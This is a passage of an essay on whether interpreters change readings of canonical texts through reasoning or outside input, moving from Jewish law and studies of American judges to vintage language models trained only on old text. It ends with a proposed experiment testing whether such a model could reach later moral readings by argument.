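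Soloveitchik's explanation is that Jews had previously learned the law in two ways, by studying books and by watching their parents, friends and neighbours. Practice did not always match the books. The traditional kosher kitchen, with separate sinks and dish towels for milk and meat, goes far beyond what the written law requires. In other places custom fell short of it. Jewish law forbids separating waste from food on the Sabbath, yet Jews have always eaten fish that day and taken out the bones. A late nineteenth-century scholar offered unconvincing justifications for this. Soloveitchik suspects that he knew how weak they were, but could not believe that millions of devout Jews had been breaking the Sabbath for two thousand years. Rabbenu Tam's generation had reasoned about its martyrs in much the same way.

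Then custom lost its authority. In the late nineteenth century, secular movements and city life began to loosen the hold of the old communities in eastern Europe. Emigration and the Holocaust completed the process. The survivors, now in America and Israel, could no longer learn how to live by watching the people around them, so they turned to books. Because the rules in the books were often more demanding than custom had been, observance became stricter.

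Both sides of the argument about internal and outside change can cite the matzah rule, because they are talking about different parts of it. The content of a reading is what it requires and the reasons for it. The trigger is whatever led a community to adopt it at that time. Scholars had worked out the content of the matzah rule from old books and arithmetic by the 1750s. The trigger, if Soloveitchik is right, was the destruction of a way of life. In Rav Ashi's ruling on weapons, by contrast, the Persians' protection of the Jews was part of the content, because he would have had no argument without it.

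The amount of matzah on a plate is a matter of rules, but the larger change in Orthodoxy looks more like a change of value, since people came to admire exactness where they had once admired doing as their parents did. They probably didn't get this from the books. The authorities who wrote the earlier codes had mostly treated common practice as a source of law in its own right, and a careful reader could have used them to defend the smaller olive. In terms of the earlier example with numbered beliefs, the migrants had come to give custom less weight, rather than discovering a new inconsistency between book and custom.

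The explanation's chronology is a weak point. The Mishnah Berurah, the code that Soloveitchik takes as the first sign of the shift, judged practice by the written sources alone, and its author finished it in 1907, before the Holocaust and much of the migration. A cause that acts over sixty or seventy years is hard to distinguish from the general effects of modernity. Comparing families could help. Some Orthodox families moved together and kept their grandparents, neighbours and synagogue, while others arrived alone. If the loss of living examples caused the shift, the families that moved together should have kept eating the smaller piece of matzah for longer.

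## Do judges read the same law differently when their lives or surroundings change?

Historians who use Soloveitchik's measurable deflection have to use flaws in a jurist's arguments to infer what influenced him. Political scientists who study American judges have an easier job because hundreds of federal judges apply the same Constitution and statutes at the same time, courts record each judge's vote, and some of the differences between the judges' lives arise by chance. They can therefore estimate whether, and roughly how much, something outside the law affects how judges apply it.

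### Judges with daughters

Chief Justice William Rehnquist spent much of his career defending the states against federal power, but in 2003 he surprised people by ruling that states had to obey the Family and Medical Leave Act. His daughter Janet was a single mother who had until recently held a demanding job, and several times that term he left work early to pick up his granddaughters from school. Journalists connected the ruling to his family life, but nobody can know how he would have ruled without a daughter.

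Comparing judges by their friends reveals little about whether surroundings change how they read the law, because people tend to choose friends who already agree with them. But judges can't choose the sex of a child, so Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, treated it as a natural experiment, in which chance replaces a researcher's random assignment. They compared only judges with the same number of children, because people with large families are more likely to have a daughter and may also differ in religion and politics. Someone with four children has about a 94 percent chance of having at least one daughter, against 50 percent for someone with one child.

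Adam Glynn and Maya Sen collected 990 cases on women's rights that the federal appeals courts decided between June 1996 and 2002, most of them about discrimination at work, and found family details for 224 of the judges. They started the day after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Virginia Military Institute to keep the leading precedent constant. Judges with at least one daughter sided with the woman, wholly or partly, about 7 percentage points more often than judges with the same number of children but no daughters. The gap between Republican and Democratic appointees was about 15 points. Having more than one daughter made no clear further difference.

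The effect was 7 points among Republican appointees and 4 among Democratic ones, and 8 points among men and 5 among women. Glynn and Sen conclude that the effect came mainly from Republican men. That is plausible, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant and only 26 of the judges compared were women, so the effect could also be similar in all groups.

Glynn and Sen also tested several explanations. If judges were trying to protect their daughters, they should have been harsher on defendants in criminal cases, especially rape cases. If daughters were lobbying their fathers, two daughters should have had more effect than one, and the fathers should probably have shifted on other subjects as well. Neither pattern appeared. Glynn and Sen lean towards the explanation that fathers learn from their daughters about difficulties that female judges have already faced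 themselves.

The experiment has a weakness, because parents can choose when to stop having children. Suppose 100 couples with traditional views about women stop as soon as they have a son, while 100 other couples stop after one child of either sex. Half of the one-child families with a son will be traditional, but none of those with a daughter will be, because traditional couples whose first child was a girl had another child. Judges with a single daughter would then vote differently from judges with a single son even if daughters had no effect on their parents' votes.

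There is a hint of something like this in the data. Among judges with two children, 32 percent of the Republicans had two boys, compared with 15 percent of the Democrats, when chance would give about 25 percent. The numbers are small enough that this could be luck. Glynn and Sen answer that if parents of daughters were simply more liberal to begin with, they would vote more liberally on everything, but a separate sample of about 3,000 cases on all subjects showed no significant effect. This is a good reply to the worry about liberalism in general, but a weaker one to the possibility that the parents differed only in their views about women.

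Even if daughters did cause the difference, whether a daughter counts as new outside input depends on the starting date. The average judge in the sample joined the court at about 50 and had probably finished having children long before 1996, so Glynn and Sen compared different judges rather than observing any judge change. Counting from the day a judge took office, the daughter was already part of what the judge knew. A vote is also not quite the same as a reading, since two judges can agree about what a statute forbids and disagree about whether a particular employer did it.

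A study of this kind can show that experience sometimes makes a difference, but not that new readings always need outside input. Judges who change their minds purely by rereading the statute should be about as common among parents of sons as among parents of daughters, so comparing the two groups can't detect them. An effect of 7 points also leaves most votes as they would have been anyway.

### Looking for the effect elsewhere

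In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) looked for the effect in what judges write. They used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space and place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. For each judge, they compared the direction from female words to male words with the direction from family words to career words. The more closely the two directions match, the more strongly the judge's written opinions associate men with careers and women with families.

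Among the 98 judges with usable data, those with a daughter scored about half a standard deviation lower on this measure of stereotyping. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level. Ash and colleagues took their family records from Glynn and Sen, so this isn't an independent replication. They also found that judges who scored one standard deviation higher voted against women's rights about 4 percentage points more often. Together, these results suggest that the difference in language would correspond to about 2 points of the 7-point difference in votes, though the measure is noisy and the true figure could be larger. They couldn't check whether a judge's language changed over time, because each judge wrote too little to divide by date.

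The evidence from politicians is mixed. The economist Ebonya Washington reported in 2008 that members of Congress with daughters voted more liberally on reproductive rights. In *Family Ties?*, Rhodes, Costa and colleagues (2019) studied men who served in Congress between 2007 and 2017 and found no effect of having daughters on their support for women's issues after accounting for party. Party discipline may leave modern congressmen little freedom to act on what they learn at home. Judges with life tenure have more freedom, so the result doesn't refute Glynn and Sen, but it is a reason not to assume that daughters have this effect on powerful men in general.

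### Does the Supreme Court follow the public?

Surroundings are harder to study than families, because all nine justices live through the same events. Researchers can't compare justices who experienced the 1960s with justices who didn't, so they have mostly asked whether the Court's decisions shift with public opinion.

Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court?*, examined 5,675 cases from 1958 to 2008. They measured public opinion with an index of "public mood", which combines many survey questions into a single score from conservative to liberal. They controlled for the ideology of the median justice, the subject of the case and the direction of the ruling under review. The estimated chance of a liberal decision was higher with a very liberal public than with a very conservative one, rising from 59 to 71 percent when the justices reviewed a conservative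 ruling and from 33 to 46 percent when they reviewed a liberal one. The ideology of the median justice mattered nearly twice as much as public mood.

Epstein and Martin were not sure what caused the link between public opinion and the Court's rulings. The justices may worry that people will stop obeying a Court that defies them. Or the same events may change the minds of the justices and the public, without any justice paying attention to polls. For example, Beverly Cook found in 1977 that federal judges gave more lenient sentences for refusing the Vietnam draft as the public turned against the war. Herbert Kritzer replied two years later that the sentences had not changed in the way opinion had, and that the judges may have come to doubt the war themselves. A ruling may also change what people think.

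Which of the first two explanations is right matters a great deal to a political scientist who wants to know whether courts are democratic. It matters less here, because a judge who fears the public and a judge who has watched the war on television have both received input from outside the statute.

The link between public opinion and the Supreme Court's decisions may be weaker than it looked. Johnson and Strother (2021), in *The Supreme Court's (Surprising?) Indifference to Public Opinion*, found a correlation across the full set of cases but no statistically significant one since 1968. This suggests that much of the overall result comes from the early years, when Earl Warren's Court was handing down liberal decisions. Johnson and Strother conclude that there is no good evidence that the justices respond to public opinion, but they don't claim to have proved that the justices ignore it.

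Peter Enns and Patrick Wohlfarth have long argued that the justices respond to public opinion, but they now think this has stopped. In *When did the Supreme Court stop caring about public opinion?*, a late 2025 article for the Los Angeles Times, they wrote that the Court's decisions often moved with public opinion under the three chief justices who served from 1953 to 2005. They found that the relationship has been negative under John Roberts, since 2005. Enns and Wohlfarth disagree with Johnson and Strother about the decades after 1968, but neither account supports a general rule that judges follow the public.

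Other polling seems to contradict them. Maya Sen, Neil Malhotra and Stephen Jessee ask Americans how they would decide the Court's major cases. According to Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court Is The Median Voter*, every major ruling they polled in the term that ended in 2025 matched the majority view. The public split 51 to 49 against religious charter schools, and the justices split 4 to 4. Both findings can be true, because a Court could become more conservative while the public became more liberal overall, and still agree with most people about the cases it heard. The law professor Richard Pildes told Adam Liptak of the New York Times that the answer can depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question.

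### New judges or changed minds

A court can also change its reading of a law when new judges join it, even if no judge changes their mind. Nearly all the studies that Epstein and Martin reviewed found that the public slowly influences the Supreme Court this way, by electing the presidents and senators who choose its members. Harvard's Ash Center describes work by Jessee, Malhotra and Sen that found the Court about halfway between Republicans and Democrats in 2010, when Anthony Kennedy was the median justice. The Court moved sharply to the right after Brett Kavanaugh replaced him in 2018.

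New judges count as outside input for the Court as an institution, but their arrival doesn't show that experience changes how any one judge reads the law. To show that, researchers need a period in which the Court's decisions changed while its membership stayed the same.

The Supreme Court's decisions after *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, come close to showing judges reading the same law differently as their surroundings change. Malhotra told Wake Up To Politics that the Court ruled to the right of the public on several major cases around that time and then moderated. The only new justice between *Dobbs* and the summer of 2025 was Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal who replaced another liberal, so appointments can't explain the shift. But the justices choose nearly all their own cases, and Malhotra suspects that they may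 decide honestly on the law while preferring to hear cases where the law and the public agree. If so, their decisions would become more popular without anyone reading the Constitution differently.

### Counting states

The justices have openly said that outside opinion matters when they judge punishments, whereas in most areas of law researchers have to look for hidden influence. The Eighth Amendment, ratified in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the Court considered the case of a soldier who had lost his citizenship because he deserted for less than a day during the Second World War. Chief Justice Warren wrote, for himself and three others, that the amendment takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". He cited a United Nations survey of 84 countries, only two of which took away citizenship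 for desertion. Justice Frankfurter asked in dissent how losing citizenship could be crueller than death, which the law also allowed for wartime desertion.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court used this test to ban the execution of people who were under 18 at the time of their crime. It had allowed such executions for crimes committed at 16 or 17 in *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989). Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, counted 30 states that now barred the practice, including 12 with no death penalty and 18 that had one but exempted juveniles. Five states had given up the practice since 1989.

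Justice Scalia used the same figures to reach the opposite conclusion. He thought states without a death penalty had expressed no view about the right age for it, so he counted only the 38 states that had one. Of those, 18, or 47 percent, barred it for juveniles. Kennedy counted all 50 states and got 30, or 60 percent. The Eighth Amendment doesn't say which method to use, so the justices had to supply a rule even though the figures were clear. The test also works in only one direction, because a state that changes its mind can't bring back a punishment the Court has banned.

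*Roper* is also a rare case in which one can separate changed minds from changed membership by hand.

| Seat | 1989 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan, then Souter | Ban | Ban |
| Marshall, then Thomas | Ban | Allow |
| Blackmun, then Breyer | Ban | Ban |
| White, then Ginsburg | Allow | Ban |
| Stevens | Ban | Ban |
| Kennedy | Allow | Ban |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor and Scalia | Allow | Allow |
| Total | 4 to ban, 5 to allow | 5 to ban, 4 to allow |

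Appointments moved one vote in each direction and cancelled out. The result changed because Kennedy did.

The new state laws were part of the outside input Kennedy received between the two decisions, and he also cited research on the immaturity of adolescents and the practice of other countries. But this input may not fully explain his change. In 1989 he had joined a passage of Scalia's opinion that refused to let the justices rely on their own judgment about whether the punishment was excessive. In 2005 he relied on that judgment as well as the count of states. Five more states would not by themselves give him a reason to think differently about a judge's role. O'Connor, who accepted the test from *Trop* and saw the same evidence, did not find a genuine national consensus.

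If one accepts the test from *Trop*, the Court didn't need a new value of its own. The test forbids what society has come to find indecent, and the Court applied it to new facts about society. Those facts were a very explicit outside input. Legislators and voters had already changed their values, and the test brought that change into constitutional law.

### New insight into an old guarantee

The majority in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which gave same-sex couples the right to marry, explained its decision differently. Kennedy, again writing for five justices, did not rest the decision on a count of states, and the couples might well have lost by a count like the one in *Roper*. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in dissent that voters and legislators had adopted same-sex marriage in only 11 states and the District of Columbia, and that the highest courts of five more states had required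 it.

Kennedy argued instead that the people who wrote and ratified the Fourteenth Amendment did not claim to know everything liberty would include. They left later generations to work it out, he wrote, and "new insights and societal understandings" can reveal an inequality nobody had noticed. He then asked why earlier decisions had protected marriage, and found reasons such as personal choice, the bond between two people and the security of their children. He thought these reasons applied equally to same-sex couples.

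This looks much more like internal change than *Roper* does. Someone could have made most of the argument from the Court's precedents after 1967, when the Court struck down bans on interracial marriage, and a couple from Minnesota soon tried. In 1972 the Court dismissed their appeal in a single sentence, finding no substantial federal question. So most of the new reading was available 43 years before the justices accepted it.

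Kennedy's opinion mentions some of what had changed in those 43 years. Psychiatrists had stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness, and many more gay people lived openly. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. The justices also heard about the plaintiffs' lives. James Obergefell had married a dying man aboard a medical plane on a runway in Maryland, and Ohio would not name him as the surviving spouse on the death certificate.

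Lessig's account of changed readings fits this well, since an argument judges once thought too absurd to answer had become serious. But no justice from 1972 was still on the Court in 2015, so the votes can't show whether the same people would have changed their minds. The votes also can't show how much of the insight came from thinking harder about liberty and how much from meeting gay couples.

### The originalist reply

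Many originalists would deny that *Roper* and *Obergefell* are interpretations at all. *What Originalism's Presence in the Overton Window Means for Civil Rights* (Walker, 2026) describes a version of originalism that gives priority to what the words of the Constitution publicly meant when they were written. On this view, what "cruel" meant in 1791 is a historical fact that later opinions about decency can't alter, so a judge who relies on those opinions is making new law and attributing it to the old text.

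Scalia applied this argument to both cases. In *Roper* he complained that the majority claimed the Constitution's meaning had changed in the 15 years since the 1989 decision, not that the decision had been wrong. In *Obergefell* he argued that when the country ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, every state limited marriage to a man and a woman, and nobody then doubted that this was constitutional. He thought this settled the matter and wanted to leave any change to voters, as he had in the Virginia Military Institute case.

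The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had answered a similar argument from Scalia in 1997. Dworkin distinguished what people in 1791 meant by "cruel" from what they expected the word to cover. If they meant to forbid whatever really is cruel, then a later judge who concludes that executing a 17-year-old is cruel is applying the original meaning, even if that result would have surprised them. Originalists worry that a principle this abstract hardly restrains judges. They also disagree about what the original meaning requires. Steven Calabresi, a founder of the conservative Federalist Society, has argued that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment protects same-sex marriage.

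The originalist objection is about what judges are entitled to do, so it doesn't affect the evidence about outside input. Scalia himself insisted that changes in society had produced these rulings. He agreed with the scholars who think interpreters find their own beliefs in the text, but unlike many of them, he thought judges could stop doing this.

Originalism has not stopped readings from changing, though. Walker connects the recent narrowing of civil rights to the spread of originalist ideas through the institutions that train and select lawyers. A judge who learns a new theory of interpretation at law school and later overturns precedents because of it has changed the law using an idea from outside the Constitution. Originalists also need historical evidence, and historians keep finding more of it. If a judge changed a reading because of a new discovery about how letters and newspapers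 used a word in 1791, that evidence would be outside input, even if the judge was applying an old value.

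## What does an AI model lack, compared with a living interpreter, once its training has ended?

Justice Kennedy voted to allow the execution of juvenile offenders in 1989 and to ban it in 2005, after he had learned of new state laws and new research. If a frozen model had been asked the same question on both dates, it would have used the same weights each time, so any difference between its answers would have come from chance or from the context.

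Left alone with its weights, a frozen model lacks most of what seems to have moved the interpreters in the earlier cases.

### What happens to people between readings

Living interpreters gain experience between one reading and the next, as Rabbi Hayyim of Volozhin did when he became responsible for a whole region. A frozen model retains nothing from one reading of a page to the next. Its training text describes grief, debt and prison at length, but people disagree about whether descriptions can replace experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites an argument by Zahavy that language models use the vocabulary of physics without the bodily experience that gives it physical meaning. The study of judges with daughters suggests that something similar may hold for moral questions. Judges without daughters had presumably read plenty about discrimination at work, yet they sided with the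 woman less often than judges with daughters did.

Interpreters also hear, often without asking, from people who live under their rulings, such as the father in the Talmud's donkey case. Users can object to a model's answer too, and the model may then give a different one. But the objection is outside input, and it is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it. The people a ruling hurts may also never use the model.

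A model has no personal stake in a ruling. For a living interpreter, such a stake can push a reading in either direction. A slaveholder's livelihood depends on one reading of Leviticus, and a father may care more about a reading that protects his daughter. Anderson, who thinks power biases people in their own favour, might count the model's lack of a stake as an advantage. But many of the arguments in a model's training text come from people who did have something to lose, and the model can reproduce their bias.

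Judges remember earlier cases and may come to doubt a rule that keeps producing bad results. A frozen model has no such memory unless someone puts the earlier cases into its context. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave several models different histories of moral choices, followed by the same new decision. The largest effect was in a Gemma model, which chose the moral option about 15 percentage points more often after a history of good choices than after a history of bad ones. In a small OLMo model, the difference was only 0.1 points. The models mostly continued the pattern they had been given, whereas Kennedy remembered the 1989 decision and still broke with it.

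Traditions also change because interpreters die or retire and people with a different upbringing replace them, as happened across the whole Supreme Court between 1972 and 2015. Developers replace their models too, often within months, but they usually train the new one on newer text. That text makes the new model different, but it is also outside input. If they retrained on the old text from different random weights, the new model would resemble the old one more closely than a new generation of interpreters resembles the last.

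Finally, a community has to adopt a reading before it changes what anyone must do. Communities took about two centuries to adopt Elijah of Vilna's calculation about matzah, and much longer to adopt Gregory of Nyssa's argument against slavery. A new reading from a frozen model is lost when the conversation ends unless a person copies it down. A popular model can give the same reading to millions of people, so it may well influence a community, but its weights stay the same whether or not anyone agrees.

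### What a frozen model has instead

A model can draw on more commentary than any scholar could read. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans points out that a model trained on everything written before 1500 would combine Chinese and Western books that no library of the time had in one collection. It would have the rival views that Rawls's wide equilibrium calls for, though they would come from traditions whose members had never met.

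Rereading also takes a model very little compute. The Torah has 5,845 verses, which makes about 17 million pairs. No rabbi could check every pair for a contradiction or a shared word, but many copies of a model could. The copies would all have the same weights, however, so they would tend to miss the same things.

The last advantage is random variation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving some new reading of Exodus, and someone asks 5,000 times, the chance that the reading comes up at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. But someone still has to recognise it among thousands of others, and picking one reading out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits of information.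 The model also doesn't become any more likely to give the new reading the next time, whereas a human reader who has a lucky idea can remember it, teach it and build on it.

### Readers with a cutoff date

These comparisons don't settle whether a model could reach a new moral reading by reasoning alone. Current models are poor subjects for testing this, because their training text includes the history of how readings changed. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight.

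*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference hindsight can make. In one experiment, a modern model with 20 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) had to identify which of two scientific theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87 percent of the time when the theories were named, but only 48 percent of the time, about chance, when the names were disguised. Relativity was an exception because its algebra made it recognizable even without its name. A modern model that derives a right to same-sex marriage from the Fourteenth Amendment may likewise be drawing on *Obergefell* from its training data.

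Vintage models, which developers train only on text written before a chosen date, are the nearest thing to an isolated reader. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Göttlich and his colleagues made Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which was trained only on text from 1700 to 1913, apart from later text that leaked in. Liu trained a similar model on classical Chinese up to the First Opium War (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026), and Kocur trained one on Polish from 1800 to 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026).

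| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Text collected for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | up to 349 million | 3.1 billion words |

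In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, so talkie is probably still the largest vintage model the public can use.

Most tests of these models have measured surprise, which is how improbable a text is under the model, in bits divided by the text's length. Levine and colleagues ran talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

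Liu tested Lüshi-1840 and a modern Chinese model on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. Lüshi-1840 needed about 4 percent fewer bits per character than the modern model for events up to 1820, and about 33 percent more for events after 1840. The ratio between the later and earlier results was 1.38 (1.326 divided by 0.958), compared with about 1 for other modern models. But the rise in bits relative to the modern model was gradual and began well before the intended cutoff. Lüshi-1840 did best on events of the 1770s, and by the 1820s it was already doing slightly worse than the modern model. The court chronicles that make up much of its Qing text end in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, its ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The results of the two versions began to diverge at events of the 1820s, where the added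 records start.

Surprise therefore measures how well the training text covers a period. It shows that a model lacks much of what later readers knew, which matters for a test of isolation, but it doesn't show whether the model could reach a later moral view.

A vintage model may also blur the disagreements within its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 187 old texts, and many of its questions require a particular writer's point of view. One asks what Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, would have said in 1922 about how much Western education in India owed to the British official Thomas Macaulay. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves. A wrong option, from a colonial report of 1882, gives Macaulay most of the credit. On questions that call for a passage in a given voice, talkie ranked a right answer first 25 percent of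 the time, compared with 14 percent for a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. So talkie does retain something of who believed what, but it mixes up opposing views too often to be much use in a debate.

### How the future leaks in

Keeping later material out has proved hard. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and several of his laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but a library may misdate a modern book, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. A moral idea can fit in a sentence, and if even one part in a thousand of talkie's training text were later material, that would be 260 million tokens, enough to fill a couple of thousand books.

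Liu's first attempt failed badly because the program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection had very little from the two centuries before 1840 but plenty of scattered material from after that year. Liu then had a modern Claude model sort most of the books by date and removed passages containing telltale names. A search for other signs still found at least four books written after 1840, along with a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

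That medical classic points to a difficulty in studying canonical texts this way. Communities keep reprinting the books they revere, and each edition tends to add the readings of its own time. Lüshi-1840's copy of the Buddhist canon comes largely from a Japanese edition of 1924 to 1934 and still contains some of the editors' remarks. All the Chinese text also has modern punctuation, and deciding where a sentence ends in an unpunctuated classic already involves interpreting it. Kocur found a related problem in translations, since a translation from the 1930s is a later reading of an older book. Material from one Polish source that was certainly too late made up only 0.04 percent of the training text, though the true share could be as high as 0.38 percent.

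Even if every training text were dated correctly, some trace of later values would remain. Evans points out that people keep what they care about, so later generations helped decide which old texts survived for a model to learn from. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, the historians Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object that talkie's sources are mostly white, male and elite, according to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). If so, talkie lacks the writing of many people who objected to the readings of their day, and those readings will look more settled than they were.

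Post-training introduces modern influence more directly. Levine and colleagues first turned etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works into questions and answers, which adds about as little modern influence as post-training can. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, rated talkie's responses to invented prompts, and the researchers trained talkie to produce more of the kinds of response it rated highly. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

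All of this is outside input if the starting date is 1930. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but a modern judge may well rate answers with a modern attitude as more helpful. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but the bits add up over a training run. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the influence, which was strong enough that a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after training. They hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

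Luo and colleagues were stricter. TypewriterLM's example answers could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose which examples to keep. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, a version of another vintage model, was post-trained on conversations from which its developer had removed strong opinions, political positions and moral judgments considered inappropriate for the period. That may suit a model meant for physics, but it would make the results of a test of moral interpretation hard to understand.

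### ProgressGym and the survey questions

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out whether an AI could learn how moral values change, because they worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinion would entrench its mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and made 18 historical models, a small one and a large one for each of nine centuries.

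They measured each model's values by asking it thousands of questions and summarising the answers as 19 numbers. Then they set three challenges. An AI had to follow the values of each century as they changed, predict those of later centuries, or interact with a simulated population without holding back its moral progress. One prediction method extended the trend. If support for a practice fell from 40 percent in one century to 30 percent in the next, the method would predict 20 percent for the century after that.

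Extending the trend predicted later values better than following the present with one standard training technique (29.5 against 23.3), but slightly worse with another (30.1 against 31.7). Qiu and colleagues call these findings exploratory and acknowledge that the historical models reflected real trends in values only to a limited extent.

ProgressGym can't show whether reasoning alone changes values, for two reasons. Qiu and colleagues made every historical model by further training Llama 3, a modern model, so even the thirteenth-century one began with modern knowledge. They also moved the simulated population from one century to the next by bringing in a model trained on new text, so every step came with outside input. Later projects, including Ranke-4B, talkie and TypewriterLM, avoided the first problem by training their models from scratch, but they aimed to limit a model's knowledge,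 not to simulate moral change.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a moral test of a vintage model. It turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences for talkie to complete with a verdict and a reason. On marriage between people of different races, talkie's chosen answer was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." Its answers also described spanking and the death penalty for murder as justifiable.

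Yakura and colleagues tested how talkie affected people's views of the past. They had 240 participants guess the answers of either talkie or a modern model, and found that guessing talkie's answers made people less inclined to think the past was more moral than the present. They did not try to argue talkie out of its verdicts, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether a vintage model can reach a later moral view by argument alone.

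### An experiment with an isolated reader

Such an experiment would need a canonical text written before the model's cutoff and a reading of it that became accepted only afterwards. The Fourteenth Amendment suits a model like talkie, whose training text includes case law. It also raises several questions whose later answers had different amounts of support in print before the cutoff.

| May a state do this under the Fourteenth Amendment? | Usual answer in 1930 | Later answer | Support for the later answer by 1930 |
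|---|---|---|---|
| Send black and white children to separate schools | Yes | No (1954) | Strong, including Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* |
| Keep women out of a state military college | Yes | No (1996) | Some, from campaigners for women's rights |
| Refuse to let two men marry | Yes | No (2015) | Almost none |

The developers would train the model from scratch, without any post-training that involved a modern judge. A model without post-training only continues text, but it would still give a verdict and a reason when completing unfinished sentences like those of Yakura and colleagues. Its weights would then stay frozen, because training a model on its own moral arguments, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did, is a different experiment.

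The researchers would first ask each question many times in several wordings and record how often the model gave the later answer. They would then add the amendment and some older commentary to the context and ask the model to look for contradictions, answer objections and give a new verdict. The instructions would have to be the same for every question, because asking whether a rule is unfair to women would already tell the model where to look. The researchers could also follow Luo and colleagues in allowing only words found in sources from before the cutoff. That would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because old words can express a modern idea. Prompts can also teach a vintage model things its training text lacked. For example, talkie wrote very simple Python programs after seeing examples.

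A change of verdict would not mean much by itself, because a long argument may shift a model's answers whatever the argument is about. The researchers would therefore need decoys, which are readings that never won acceptance, such as that equal protection forbids a minimum voting age. Suppose that after the reasoning stage the later reading on women's admission rises from 5 percent to 30 percent, while the decoy rises from 5 percent to 25 percent. Only the 5-point difference between the two gains would suggest that the text and commentary favoured the later reading.

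Questions about later events can detect some leakage of later writing into a model's training data, but none of Liu's tests on Lüshi-1840 revealed the late material that Liu already knew was there. A better control would be to train more copies of the model with small, known amounts of later writing mixed in. If a small amount produced the same shift in verdicts, the researchers couldn't rule out an undetected leak in the original.

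A model that shifts to a new reading may be reviving a minority view from its training text, as a rabbi might revive Eliezer's. To test this, someone would have to find and remove every training passage that supported the later view, then train another copy. If the shift disappeared, the original model had probably revived the minority reading. That would still be internal change, but much less impressive than deriving the reading afresh. Removing the dissent completely might be impossible, because writers can imply a view without stating it, and the premises for an argument look a lot like the argument.

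The experiment would be easier to interpret if it succeeded than if it failed, because a vintage model that stuck to the views of 1930 might be too weak to follow the argument. Luo and colleagues report that TypewriterLM scored 43 percent on a standard set of easy school science questions, compared with 56 percent for talkie and 77 percent for a modern model smaller than either. Researchers could test for this weakness with an invented legal code that hid a contradiction about something morally trivial, such as who must repair a fence. If the model couldn't find that contradiction, they could conclude very little from its failure to find one in the law on women.

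## Can an AI model change its values by reasoning over what it already holds?

No one seems to have run that experiment, but researchers have had ordinary models work on moral questions in a nearly closed loop, where a model produces, judges or learns from its own output with little added from outside. Some also trained the model on its own writing. This changes its weights, so the model is no longer frozen, but any new value would still have to come from what it already held. There is always some outside input, even if only a question or an instruction, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing what it was.

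### Judging its own arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) reports an experiment by a Google DeepMind team on whether a model that learned to argue better would also judge better. A large model first collected 185 moral dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It wrote out each situation and its two conflicting duties in formal logic. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, then tested whether someone in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. This test left 156 dilemmas.

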